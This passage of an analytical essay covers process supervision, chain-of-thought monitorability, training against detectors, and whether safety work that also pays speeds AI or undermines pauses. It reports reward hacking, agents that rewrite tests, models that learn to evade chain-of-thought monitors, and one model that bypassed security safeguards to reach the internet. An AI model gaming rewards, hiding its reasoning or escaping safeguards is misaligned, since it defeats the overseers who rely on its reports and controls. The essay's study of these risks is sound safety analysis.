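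The first difficulty for someone marking each line of a model's work is deciding whether a failed attempt is a mistake. On a hard problem, the model may try an approach, find that it fails and learn something useful from the failure. This difficulty is easy to miss in school mathematics, where each line is a step.

*Stop Summation* (2025) describes reward hacking in a model that learned to write more steps that looked like thinking and fewer that solved anything. The usual method had added up the scores of the steps, so extra steps could raise the total even if they solved nothing. If every step scores 0.6, three steps score 1.8 and ten score 6. Scoring a solution by its worst step removes that incentive, since both solutions then get 0.6. But the researchers also had to add a reward for correct final answers, and when they doubled the weight of the step scores in one experiment, training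 collapsed after 365 updates. A commenter on Christiano's 2023 essay about agents had anticipated the general problem, warning that an AI may learn to exploit another AI that scores its proposed actions.

A learned judge of steps is a problem for Ought's argument because it gives the model a measure of success to cheat on, which process supervision was supposed to remove. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that if the judge rewards steps that merely look plausible, a model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates outcome rewards as the hardest to hack.

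But this advantage depends on how the outcome is checked. A program that compares a number with the answer key is hard to fool, while a neural network that guesses whether an essay is good is much easier to fool, although it also judges an outcome. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models, both those that judge outcomes and those that judge reasoning steps. It needed learned reward models for general conversation, but used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because it had found that more of this training could lead to reward hacking.

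#### Process supervision without people

Researchers kept building process reward models but changed how they labelled the training data. *MM-PRM* (2025) explains that human labelling is too slow and expensive to scale, especially in subjects that need experts. Several teams replaced it with an automatic method. They take a partly finished solution, let a model complete it many times, and score the latest step by the fraction of completions that reach the right answer. If 12 of 16 do, the step scores 0.75.

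The automatic method is much cheaper, and its feedback still shows which step went wrong. But it abandons the reason for thinking process supervision was safer. Ought wanted people to judge whether a step was sensible, whereas the automatic method scores a step only by whether it tends to lead to a good result. If an AI salesman is scored on sales, a lie that makes a sale more likely gets a high score. Uesato and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that someone who evaluates steps may really be judging them by their outcomes. Competition preserved the name "process supervision" and the part of it that made training more efficient.

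Ought's prediction about tasks that nobody can check has proved more accurate. DeepSeek says that its method depends on a reliable reward, which is hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks remains an open problem. For these tasks it used examples that people had helped to write, and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. So outcome training was less useful where outcomes were hard to measure. But DeepSeek didn't use process supervision for those tasks either. It trained its model to give answers that a reward model scored highly, much as InstructGPT's developers had done.

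### The argument about agents, two years on

Christiano's critic objected in 2023 that companies would improve their agents mainly by training them end to end on results rather than by splitting tasks into readable steps. Christiano guessed that end-to-end training would make "at most marginal differences".

The critic was right about the training method. Rewarding results produced an increase from 15.6% to 77.9%, which is more than marginal. Christiano had also thought that models got their ability to reason in writing almost entirely by copying people. R1-Zero got much better at it without any human examples during this stage of training. However, DeepSeek says the underlying model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including some answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have been learning which of its existing ways of reasoning worked.

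Christiano was right that written reasoning would matter increasingly. Outcome training made the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero far longer, and the model improved by reasoning this way. The critic had expected models to do more of their planning internally.

So the objection defeated the safety argument, though it wasn't right about everything. Companies kept the visible steps because the models needed them, but dropped the restraint that made the steps trustworthy, which was not rewarding the model for the final result. Christiano had allowed for this in the discussion, where he said there was a good chance that training purely on an overseer's opinion of each action wouldn't be competitive, and that developers might have to bring in outcomes carefully. He had also limited his claim to better ways of organising an agent's steps. But someone who relied on the broader claim in 2023,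 and worked on agents because they thought agents were the safe path, would have helped build a market for a kind of training that Christiano wasn't defending.

### Reasoning that people can read

A chain of thought is still useful for supervising a model after outcome training. If a coding agent writes that it will make the tests pass by changing them, a person or another AI can read this and stop the agent. A chain of thought is *monitorable* to the extent that reading it reveals what the model is doing or plans to do.

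DeepSeek's experience shows that customers will support some kinds of readability. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, which made it hard to follow. For the commercial version, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the right language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

This made the model slightly worse at its tasks, a small alignment tax that DeepSeek accepted voluntarily because people prefer reasoning they can read. DeepSeek had first tried to make the model more readable by training it on a few thousand conversational examples. That cut its AIME score from 77.9% to 59.0%, which DeepSeek blames on the small number of examples. Later training raised the score to 79.8%, but R1 still scored lower than the unreadable R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%).

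A chain of thought can be fully readable and still leave out the real reason for an action. The language reward improves only readability. Customers notice when a chain of thought mixes languages, but they may never notice that it omits something.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied the second in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They used a model to monitor an AI agent's chain of thought on coding tasks, and found this far better at catching reward hacking than monitoring only the agent's actions. It worked even when the monitor was weaker than the agent, which is encouraging because people will eventually have to supervise AIs more capable than the ones they trust most.

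Baker and colleagues then penalised agents whenever the monitor flagged cheating. A little of this training made the agents both better behaved and more capable, but with too much, they kept cheating and the monitor caught less of it. The researchers therefore recommend that developers not train strongly on the chain of thought, even when it contains something they dislike, and accept any resulting loss of performance or good behaviour as a "monitorability tax".

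This reverses the usual advice about safety training. In training R1, DeepSeek rewarded helpfulness based only on the final summary, partly to avoid interfering with the model's reasoning, but it judged harmlessness on the reasoning as well. That is thorough if the goal is to prevent harmful text, but anyone who wants to use the chain of thought as evidence would prefer that it weren't trained this way. A company that sells access to a model's reasoning also has a commercial reason to make it polite, even if that makes it less useful as evidence.

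In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from universities, safety organisations and several competing AI companies ask developers to preserve the ability to monitor models by reading their chains of thought. They call this ability fragile because more training on outcomes could make the text drift away from ordinary language, training on the text itself could make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning, and new kinds of network might reason without writing anything down. They want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model.

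OpenAI published such measurements in *Monitoring Monitorability* in December 2025. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to have damaged monitorability much. The paper also reports that a smaller model with a longer chain of thought can match a bigger model with a shorter one and is easier to monitor, which is close to what Christiano had proposed in 2023. However, the smaller model uses more computing to produce each answer.

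A company pays this price on every question a customer asks, so a rival that uses the larger model and less text can answer sooner and charge less. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra had decreased, but it released the model anyway. The next model, GPT-6.2, was better at avoiding monitors of this kind in some tests. Neither fact shows that models are hiding elaborate plots. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing bad news about its own product, but it is easier for a company to measure monitorability than to refuse to sell a model that has less of it.

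### Designs without a market

The most restrictive designs have mostly avoided competition by relying on donors and governments. Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million in donations to develop Scientist AI, a predictor. More recent descriptions of the design are still mostly about how to train it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which began under David Dalrymple and aims to guarantee safety using models, specifications and proofs.

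This kind of funding is sensible for designs that aren't profitable yet, as it was for solar power, but it means we can't yet learn from either project what companies would do. A predictor that can't act and a system that waits for proofs both lack something that customers want. There is no sign so far of demand for them in the general market, so the case for funding them has to be based on what they might offer a government or a cautious buyer.

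Elicit, which became a separate company from Ought in 2023, has to sell its product. Its tool for systematic reviews still leads users through separate stages, such as searching for papers, screening them and extracting data, and provides supporting passages for people to check. Researchers need those stages because a review is worth little to them if nobody can trace its conclusions. In this market, factored cognition has a commercial purpose as well as a safety one.

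Ought imagined training a separate model for each small job, with feedback on that job only. Elicit now uses general-purpose language models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and those companies decide how to train them. Users benefit from being able to inspect how the work was divided and check each piece. But the safety argument also depended on the models for small jobs never having learned to pursue a larger result, and Elicit can't ensure that by arranging other companies' models.

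### Training on what researchers see inside

Researchers face the same choice with interpretability as with chains of thought. If they find a signal inside a network that tracks, say, whether the model believes what it is writing, they can use it as a warning or as a reward in training. Using it as a reward is more attractive commercially. Goodfire, which wants engineers to design AI deliberately, has used signals from inside a language model to train it to make up fewer facts, which customers will certainly pay for.

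Critics think training against a detector is a mistake because of a problem Baker and colleagues found with written reasoning. Training may change the behaviour or only the signal, and researchers can't then use the signal to find out which. Suppose a model tells 100 lies per thousand answers, and a detector catches 90 of them. Training against the detector might reduce the lies to 20. But if it also makes some lies harder to detect, so that the detector misses all 20, twice as many lies go undetected as before, and people stop looking because the detector no longer finds any.

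Supporters reply that developers already train on much cruder signals, such as human approval, and that a more precise one could do less damage. Developers can also read the signal from a frozen copy of the model, which training can't alter, and keep other detectors out of training to check the result. These are good ideas, and they may be enough for ordinary errors that people can verify independently. I would be much more reluctant to use the method against deception, where the detector may provide the only evidence. A company under pressure to fix a visible fault will be tempted to train on every detector it has, because the ones it holds back earn it no money.

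### What the models needed

The safety features that lasted were the ones that models or customers needed anyway. Reasoning models need to write out their steps on hard problems, so companies kept the written steps. Researchers need to trace a claim to its source, so Elicit kept its work divided into stages. DeepSeek's customers wanted reasoning in one language, and DeepSeek provided it even though this slightly reduced performance.

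The features companies could drop were restraints on training. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for its final answers and their format, without people approving its steps, and it became much more capable at mathematics. A model's written reasoning can also be incomplete and still help it reach the answer. Ought and Christiano expected safety because of human-approved steps and complete reasoning, but a customer looking at the finished product usually can't tell whether those features are there.

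Outsiders can at least test whether a model's reasoning is monitorable. An evaluator with access to the full chain of thought can measure how often it reveals misbehaviour and compare that rate with those of equally capable models. If buyers or regulators required a good result, a company that let monitorability fall would lose sales or permission to release its model, so preserving monitorability would become part of making the product.

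## How the answer changes if AI should be slowed or paused

A technique that brings AGI a month closer does harm only if people would have used that month to become safer. How much safer they would have become depends on how they would have spent the month, and on whether they could get many more months by deliberately slowing AI down. Two people can therefore agree on all the technique's effects and still disagree about whether to welcome it.

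A simple rule puts the trade into numbers. It is only an illustration, and anyone who uses it has to guess the inputs. Let $R$ be the number of percentage points by which a windfall cuts the risk of catastrophe, $t$ the time it costs in years, and $v$ the number of points of risk that each extra year would remove. The windfall is worth it if

$$R > v\,t$$

Suppose the commercial success of a safety technique brings AGI four weeks closer, the upper end of Paul Christiano's estimate for the release of ChatGPT. Four weeks is about 0.077 years, so if a year of delay would cut the risk by 1 percentage point, the technique has to cut it by more than about 0.08 points to make up for the lost time. If a year of delay would cut the risk by 5 points, the threshold rises to about 0.38. A technique that only made chatbots more polite might not reach even the lower threshold.

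### What waiting costs

The rule assumes that waiting does no harm, but people will die before they can benefit from safe AI, and a pandemic or nuclear war could strike in the meantime. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), which Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic wrote in a personal capacity, puts the average person's risk of dying at 0.75% a year and the risk of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI at 0.1% a year. By his estimates, even if safe superintelligence would end both risks, delay is worthwhile as long as each year of it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks that is easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

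Nick Bostrom is less keen on waiting. In a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith discusses, he considers only people who are alive now and puts their risk of death at 2.5% a year, as if the average person had 40 years left. On those assumptions, a delay of a few years can be worthwhile, but one of a decade or more generally isn't. This holds even if AI would initially be 99% likely to kill everyone, because the result depends on how fast the risk falls. Carlsmith thinks the 2.5% is too high and that leaving out future people is a glaring moral omission.

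If waiting a year adds $b$ points of other risk, the rule becomes $R > (v-b)\,t$. The table shows how many points of risk a windfall must remove to make up for four lost weeks.

| Other risk from waiting a year | If a year of delay removes 1 point of AI risk | If it removes 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 points (other existential catastrophes) | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 points (Carlsmith's risk of death) | 0.02 | 0.33 |
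| 2.5 points (Bostrom's risk of death) | −0.12 | 0.19 |

The negative number means the speed-up is good in itself, so the windfall could raise the risk from AI slightly and still be worth it. Oddly, the table also implies that someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and that another year of research would barely change this, should place little value on a month of research. The month matters to them only if it could lead to something else, such as a lasting ban.

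### Whether a month lost now stays lost

An *overhang* is unused potential for progress that builds up while development is held back and can be released quickly later. Christiano relied on this idea when he defended RLHF in 2023. He argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt once they noticed. Likewise, a company that spends less on bigger models now can increase its spending faster later. He thought these effects cancelled most of the benefit of avoiding RLHF.

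A commenter on Conjecture's essay against accelerating AI roughly estimated that making AI a year more advanced today might bring AGI only half a year sooner, because building chip factories, training researchers and developing products also take time. The commenter also suggested that a year close to the arrival of dangerous AI may be worth more than a year now, since researchers will have better models to study and more people will take the danger seriously. If it is worth twice as much, the half year regained later makes up for the year lost now.

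On these figures, a windfall that brings AGI four weeks closer removes eight weeks early on and adds four near the end. This leaves total risk unchanged if early years each remove 1 point of risk and late years remove 2, but adds the full 0.08 points if all years reduce risk equally. The commenter didn't conclude that speeding up AI was good, and thought it had probably been harmful since about the time of GPT-3. The argument also gets weaker as AGI gets closer, because a windfall then removes weeks that reduce risk more and leaves little time to regain any.

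There isn't much evidence that time lost to an early advance is regained through slower progress later. Another commenter described preliminary, unpublished work on the history of AI and other technologies that found no sign that a large advance slowed later ones. The data were limited and came mostly from technologies whose growth had not yet begun to level off, so the work could easily have missed such an effect.

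Conjecture objects that there is no clear difference between using up an overhang and discovering new capabilities. One commenter sympathetic to this objection said that using up an overhang would clearly be good only if somebody else were nearly certain to use it up anyway, and if doing it early didn't attract investment or lead to further discoveries. In the ideal case, a button would deliver half of all the remaining research at once and then stop research for as long as it had saved, so AGI would arrive on the original date. In the worst case, using up the overhang is the only step left before AGI, so pressing the button would be a disaster.

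Windfalls are unlikely to meet the condition about investment, because they make money and so tend to attract new investors. The overhang argument is a stronger defense of a technique that nobody can sell, because such a technique is less likely to attract investment.

### If nobody can slow AI down

People who think a slowdown is impossible often conclude that they can only influence what kind of AI companies build. They have the most reason to like windfalls, especially ones that make a safer design profitable. But "nobody can slow AI down" can mean two things.

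The claim that AI can't be slowed can mean that AGI will arrive on the same date whatever anyone does. Then $t$, the time lost, is zero, and every windfall that removes any risk is worth it. The claim can also mean that nobody can persuade companies and governments to hold back. This is much easier to believe, but it doesn't make speed irrelevant. A popular product can still attract money and bring AGI closer, so the rule applies unchanged. If anything, losing time is more serious in this case, because nobody can negotiate to get it back.

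Even the second claim may be too pessimistic. Carlsmith gives an example in which a country does better by not racing if its rival doesn't race either. If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction. If your rival builds it first, the chance is 60%, perhaps because you trust your own safety work more. If neither country rushes, it is 10%. People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

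A country has a reason to rush if its rival will rush, but if its rival will wait, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, so a country that treats a race as inevitable helps to cause one. Carlsmith accepts that this reasoning doesn't apply to a government that doesn't believe in the danger, since it may rush regardless.

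A windfall changes the numbers in this game. Suppose a new safety technique cuts the risk of rushing from 50% to 15%. If your country was going to rush anyway, the technique removes 35 points of risk. If it would otherwise have waited, it may now decide to rush, because a chance to win the race adds only 5 points of risk. The technique would then have raised the risk from 10% to 15%. This is risk compensation again, between countries instead of companies, and it matters unless you are sure that both countries will rush.

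### If AI should stop later

In a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, one safety researcher proposed a *conditional pause*. Developers would carry on until a model reached a set level of danger in standard tests, then stop until they could show that the risk wouldn't arise. For example, they might have to stop once a model could do 80% of the subtasks needed to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running, with 80% reliability.

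The alternative is an unconditional pause, such as an immediate ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4. The researcher preferred to wait because there would then be better models to study during the pause, and because clearer evidence of danger would probably make governments willing to pause for longer. It is also easier to get people to agree not to build something dangerous than to give up something they are already doing. And a ban based on computing power has to keep getting stricter, because the computing needed for a dangerous model falls over time. The researcher assumed it falls by half an order of magnitude, or about threefold, each year, in which case the limit has to fall at the same rate.

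Critics replied that governments can't wait until there are signs of danger to start preparing. A national law can take a year or more to pass, and climate treaties have taken a decade or longer to negotiate. A conditional pause is also more complicated than a ban, so companies may find it easier to evade.

On this view, a windfall that speeds up AI does less harm to research than it would otherwise. If the windfall moves the trigger from month 24 to month 23, the pause starts a month earlier but can still last until the developers have the evidence they need. But governments have a month less to prepare. If inspectors won't be ready until month 24, companies can build dangerous models without inspection for a month.

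A supporter of a conditional pause should care more about the kind of windfall than its effect on speed, and should welcome the kind that finds faults. Better tests and monitors help people notice when to stop, and they also help a developer show that it is safe to continue. A technique that removes the warning signs but leaves the danger is much worse, because the pause might never start. Ryan Greenblatt suspected that OpenAI's improved test results for GPT-6 Astra came from such a technique.

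### If AI should stop now

People who want an immediate pause count a cost that the rule leaves out. A windfall takes time, and it can also make a pause less likely. It gives companies more money to lose and more customers who would miss the product, and it removes some of the embarrassing failures that might have persuaded voters to demand a stop. If a pause would cut the risk by $V$ points and a windfall lowers the probability of getting one by $q$, the windfall is worth it only if

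$$R > v\,t + q\,V$$

Suppose a pause would cut the risk by 10 points, and the windfall lowers the chance of a pause by 1 percentage point, so that $q$ is 0.01. That adds 0.1 points of risk, more than the 0.08 points from losing four weeks. If a pause would instead cut the risk by 50 points, the same $q$ adds 0.5 points. In principle, $q$ can also be negative, meaning that the work makes a pause more likely. For example, an interpretability tool that caught a model plotting against its developers might do more to bring about a pause than years of campaigning.

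Connor Leahy and Gabe complain about people who say that stopping AGI would be great but is infeasible, then advocate something milder and take care not to sound extreme. They say they have met too many such people among safety researchers, investors and politicians. The stag hunt partly supports their complaint, since a stop looks less feasible when the people who want one keep quiet. However, someone can campaign openly for a pause and still work on a windfall in case the campaign fails.

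#### Why some people oppose a pause

One opponent in the 2023 debate argued that a pause would be harmful whether it failed or succeeded. If only some countries paused, research would move to less careful ones, and a sudden end to the pause would bring a burst of rapid progress. A worldwide pause would probably need a global government to enforce it. The opponent put the resulting chance of tyranny at 30 to 40%, compared with an existential risk of only 1 to 2% from a technical failure of alignment.

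On those figures, a pause can remove at most 2 points of that risk. If that took ten years, each year would remove 0.2 points on average, and a windfall that brought AI forward by four weeks would need to remove only 0.015 points to make up for it. So an optimist about alignment has little reason to worry about speed, and can welcome most windfalls without settling the questions about overhangs or investment.

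The opponent also thought alignment research needs better models. Before GPT-3, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, and the opponent thought their theories had achieved very little. During a pause, the field might go back to speculation that nobody could test. One critic replied that the failure of the old theories doesn't show that the newer methods work. RLHF might just teach a model to play a nicer character, and then a pause would interrupt less progress.

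Other critics thought the opponent was attacking a pause nobody had proposed. They wanted to restrict dangerous models while countries negotiated lasting rules, and they didn't want to lift every limit afterwards. They also thought enforcement through an ordinary treaty with inspections was very different from enforcement by a new world body with its own military. Treaties have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without creating a world government. Another participant answered that the most powerful countries had built huge nuclear arsenals first, and that no comparably useful and powerful technology had been effectively banned in the last 150 years. The critics cited bans on human cloning and on CFCs (chemicals that damage the ozone layer) as counterexamples, though neither technology could make its owner as powerful as AI could.

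Carlsmith takes a position between them. He shares the worry about concentrated power, especially if one country uses military dominance to enforce a pause, and he worries that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian rivals. But he thinks restraint lasting at least a few years is possible and worth serious effort. He disagrees with campaigners who want safety researchers to stop technical work and promote a ban instead, because technical work decides the outcome in many plausible futures.

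Avoiding all safety work that might speed up AI would also set safety research back. A commenter on Conjecture's essay estimated the harm that safety research does by speeding up AI at 1 to 10% of the good it does, and guessed that it was nearer 1%. The commenter thought that giving up 30% of possible research topics would set safety research back at least two to four times as much as doing 30% less research, because the remaining topics would become crowded. These guesses are about safety research in general, and windfalls probably speed up AI more than the average safety project does, since by definition they also have to make money.

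### If a pause already holds

If a pause is working, a windfall can't bring AGI closer until the pause ends, so the time lost looks close to zero. That is true only if the pause also covers ideas, which are harder to police than hardware. Governments can find data centres because they are large and use a lot of electricity, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, but a better training method can exist on one researcher's laptop.

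Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the computing power of a paused leader would catch up in a little over two years. A project with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. Progress might be slower during a pause, because fewer people would be working on AI, with less computing power for experiments, but automated AI research could speed it up.

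Suppose that during a pause, a safety team publishes a method that also cuts the computing needed for training by 20%. At the estimated rate, that equals about two and a half months of ordinary progress, so the rogue project would catch up that much sooner. Publishing a better monitor for AI agents would give the rogue project almost no help in catching up, because it wouldn't reduce the computing needed for training.

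The method also adds to the overhang. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, then after a 12-month ban on large training runs, the same chips can do the work of 2.8 times as many, or 3.5 times as many with the safety team's method. If every company starts its biggest possible run on the day the ban ends, the next models could be far more capable than any that researchers studied during the pause.

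Carlsmith would avoid that by requiring developers to meet a safety standard before each new level of capability, instead of imposing a single pause that ends all at once. This would make the jump smaller, though companies could still use their accumulated ideas to pass through the early levels quickly.

Someone also has to decide whether a developer has met the standard, and a windfall can supply the evidence. If the evidence is good, the pause has served its purpose. If the technique only makes models behave well in tests, the windfall ends the pause too soon, and all the time the pause would otherwise have provided is lost. A conditional pause carries the same danger, except that here the misleading result lets developers restart when they should have stayed stopped.

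Agreements between rival countries are also difficult because a country may have to prove its next model is safe by showing how it works to inspectors, some of whom may be loyal to a rival. Carlsmith expects any secrets in the evidence to leak, possibly to illicit projects as well. Revealing a safety technique that also improves capabilities would show a rival how to build a stronger model. A technique with no commercial value would be easier to share.

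### The slowdowns of 2026

Until 2026, people could dismiss most of this as hypothetical because no leading company had slowed down. That year, an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, called for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes this to mean controlling when developers in one country or worldwide build AIs above a specified level of capability. It suggests that US regulation might be a good place to start.

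A slowdown can be compatible with commercially valuable safety work. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes one person's list of what they would do with slower development, which includes much better interpretability, practice for independent auditors, and a big effort to automate alignment research. Companies already pay for interpretability tools and tests, so some of the work that would make a slowdown useful could also make money.

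*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier* (Siegler, 2026) describes the leading companies as "sort of paused" by August, without a formal agreement. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them bypassed its security safeguards and accessed the internet without authorisation. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that companies must improve models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up.

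Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists the steps Amodei proposed. Independent evaluators would work inside each leading company, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would then seek cooperation with authoritarian states where possible. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, but governments did not, as Alberto describes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

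Anthropic then slowed down on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had postponed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic had decided to require more safety than it could yet provide. No incident forced the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable, Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

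#### How much time this buys

If Anthropic's six weeks delayed AGI by six weeks, they would reduce risk by 0.12 points at 1 point per year of delay, or by 0.58 at 5 points per year. That is more than the risk added by losing four weeks to a windfall. But the delay to AGI is probably much shorter, because Anthropic's rivals can keep training and Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments, which Amodei says will make up some of the lost time. The 14-day wait is an even smaller step, since researchers can keep using the previous model during it.

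The limits that companies choose also affect which windfalls still speed up AI. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI suggested measuring the pace of progress by the perplexity of models after pre-training. A limit based on that measure would cover an advance like H3, which used interpretability findings to improve next-word prediction. It would not cover RLHF or rewarding models for correct answers, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, because developers use both after pre-training.

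A slowdown can be profitable. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian market commentary, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, only 27% of it on serving paying customers. The rest, about $6.5 billion, went to training, research, free users and other uses. A company that trains less can spend less and concentrate on selling the models it already has. If a delay improves both safety and profits within a year, it meets James Brady's definition of an alignment windfall without speeding up AI. The delay probably stays profitable only as long as rivals don't use the time to build something much better.

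Amodei's reasons for staying in the race also resemble the commercial case for windfalls. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but says Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. If Anthropic's standards are far too low, as he believes, getting everyone to copy them does too little good to justify a faster race. He adds that a company in second place could set the same example.

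#### Whether slowing down still looks impossible

In 2026, the two leading AI companies showed that they will sometimes hold back. Both delayed training, one of them without an accident forcing it to, and both said publicly that AI needs limits. Each could see the other holding back, which matters in a stag hunt, a game where cooperating is a player's best choice only if the others cooperate too.

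It still appears that nobody can hold back the whole field for years. These delays lasted weeks, and the companies that chose them can end them. Amodei himself thinks only a law can ensure that everyone complies, and in September neither the US nor the Chinese government wanted a slowdown. A US law has become easier to imagine, because power in Washington is about to shift and Lotz reports growing calls there for restrictions on AI. An agreement with China remains much harder. The most plausible future now seems to be a series of short, conditional delays, some perhaps backed by national laws.

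That makes the condition for restarting more important than the date. Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January, so a technique that improved its safeguards in December could bring the next training run forward. That may be worth losing a few weeks of delay if the technique actually makes the next model safer. For now Anthropic decides that for itself, while the shareholders it gained by raising $81.3 billion on the stock market, eleven days before announcing the delay, wait for the next model. The embedded evaluators that Amodei has proposed could at least check the decision if they see the evidence before training restarts.
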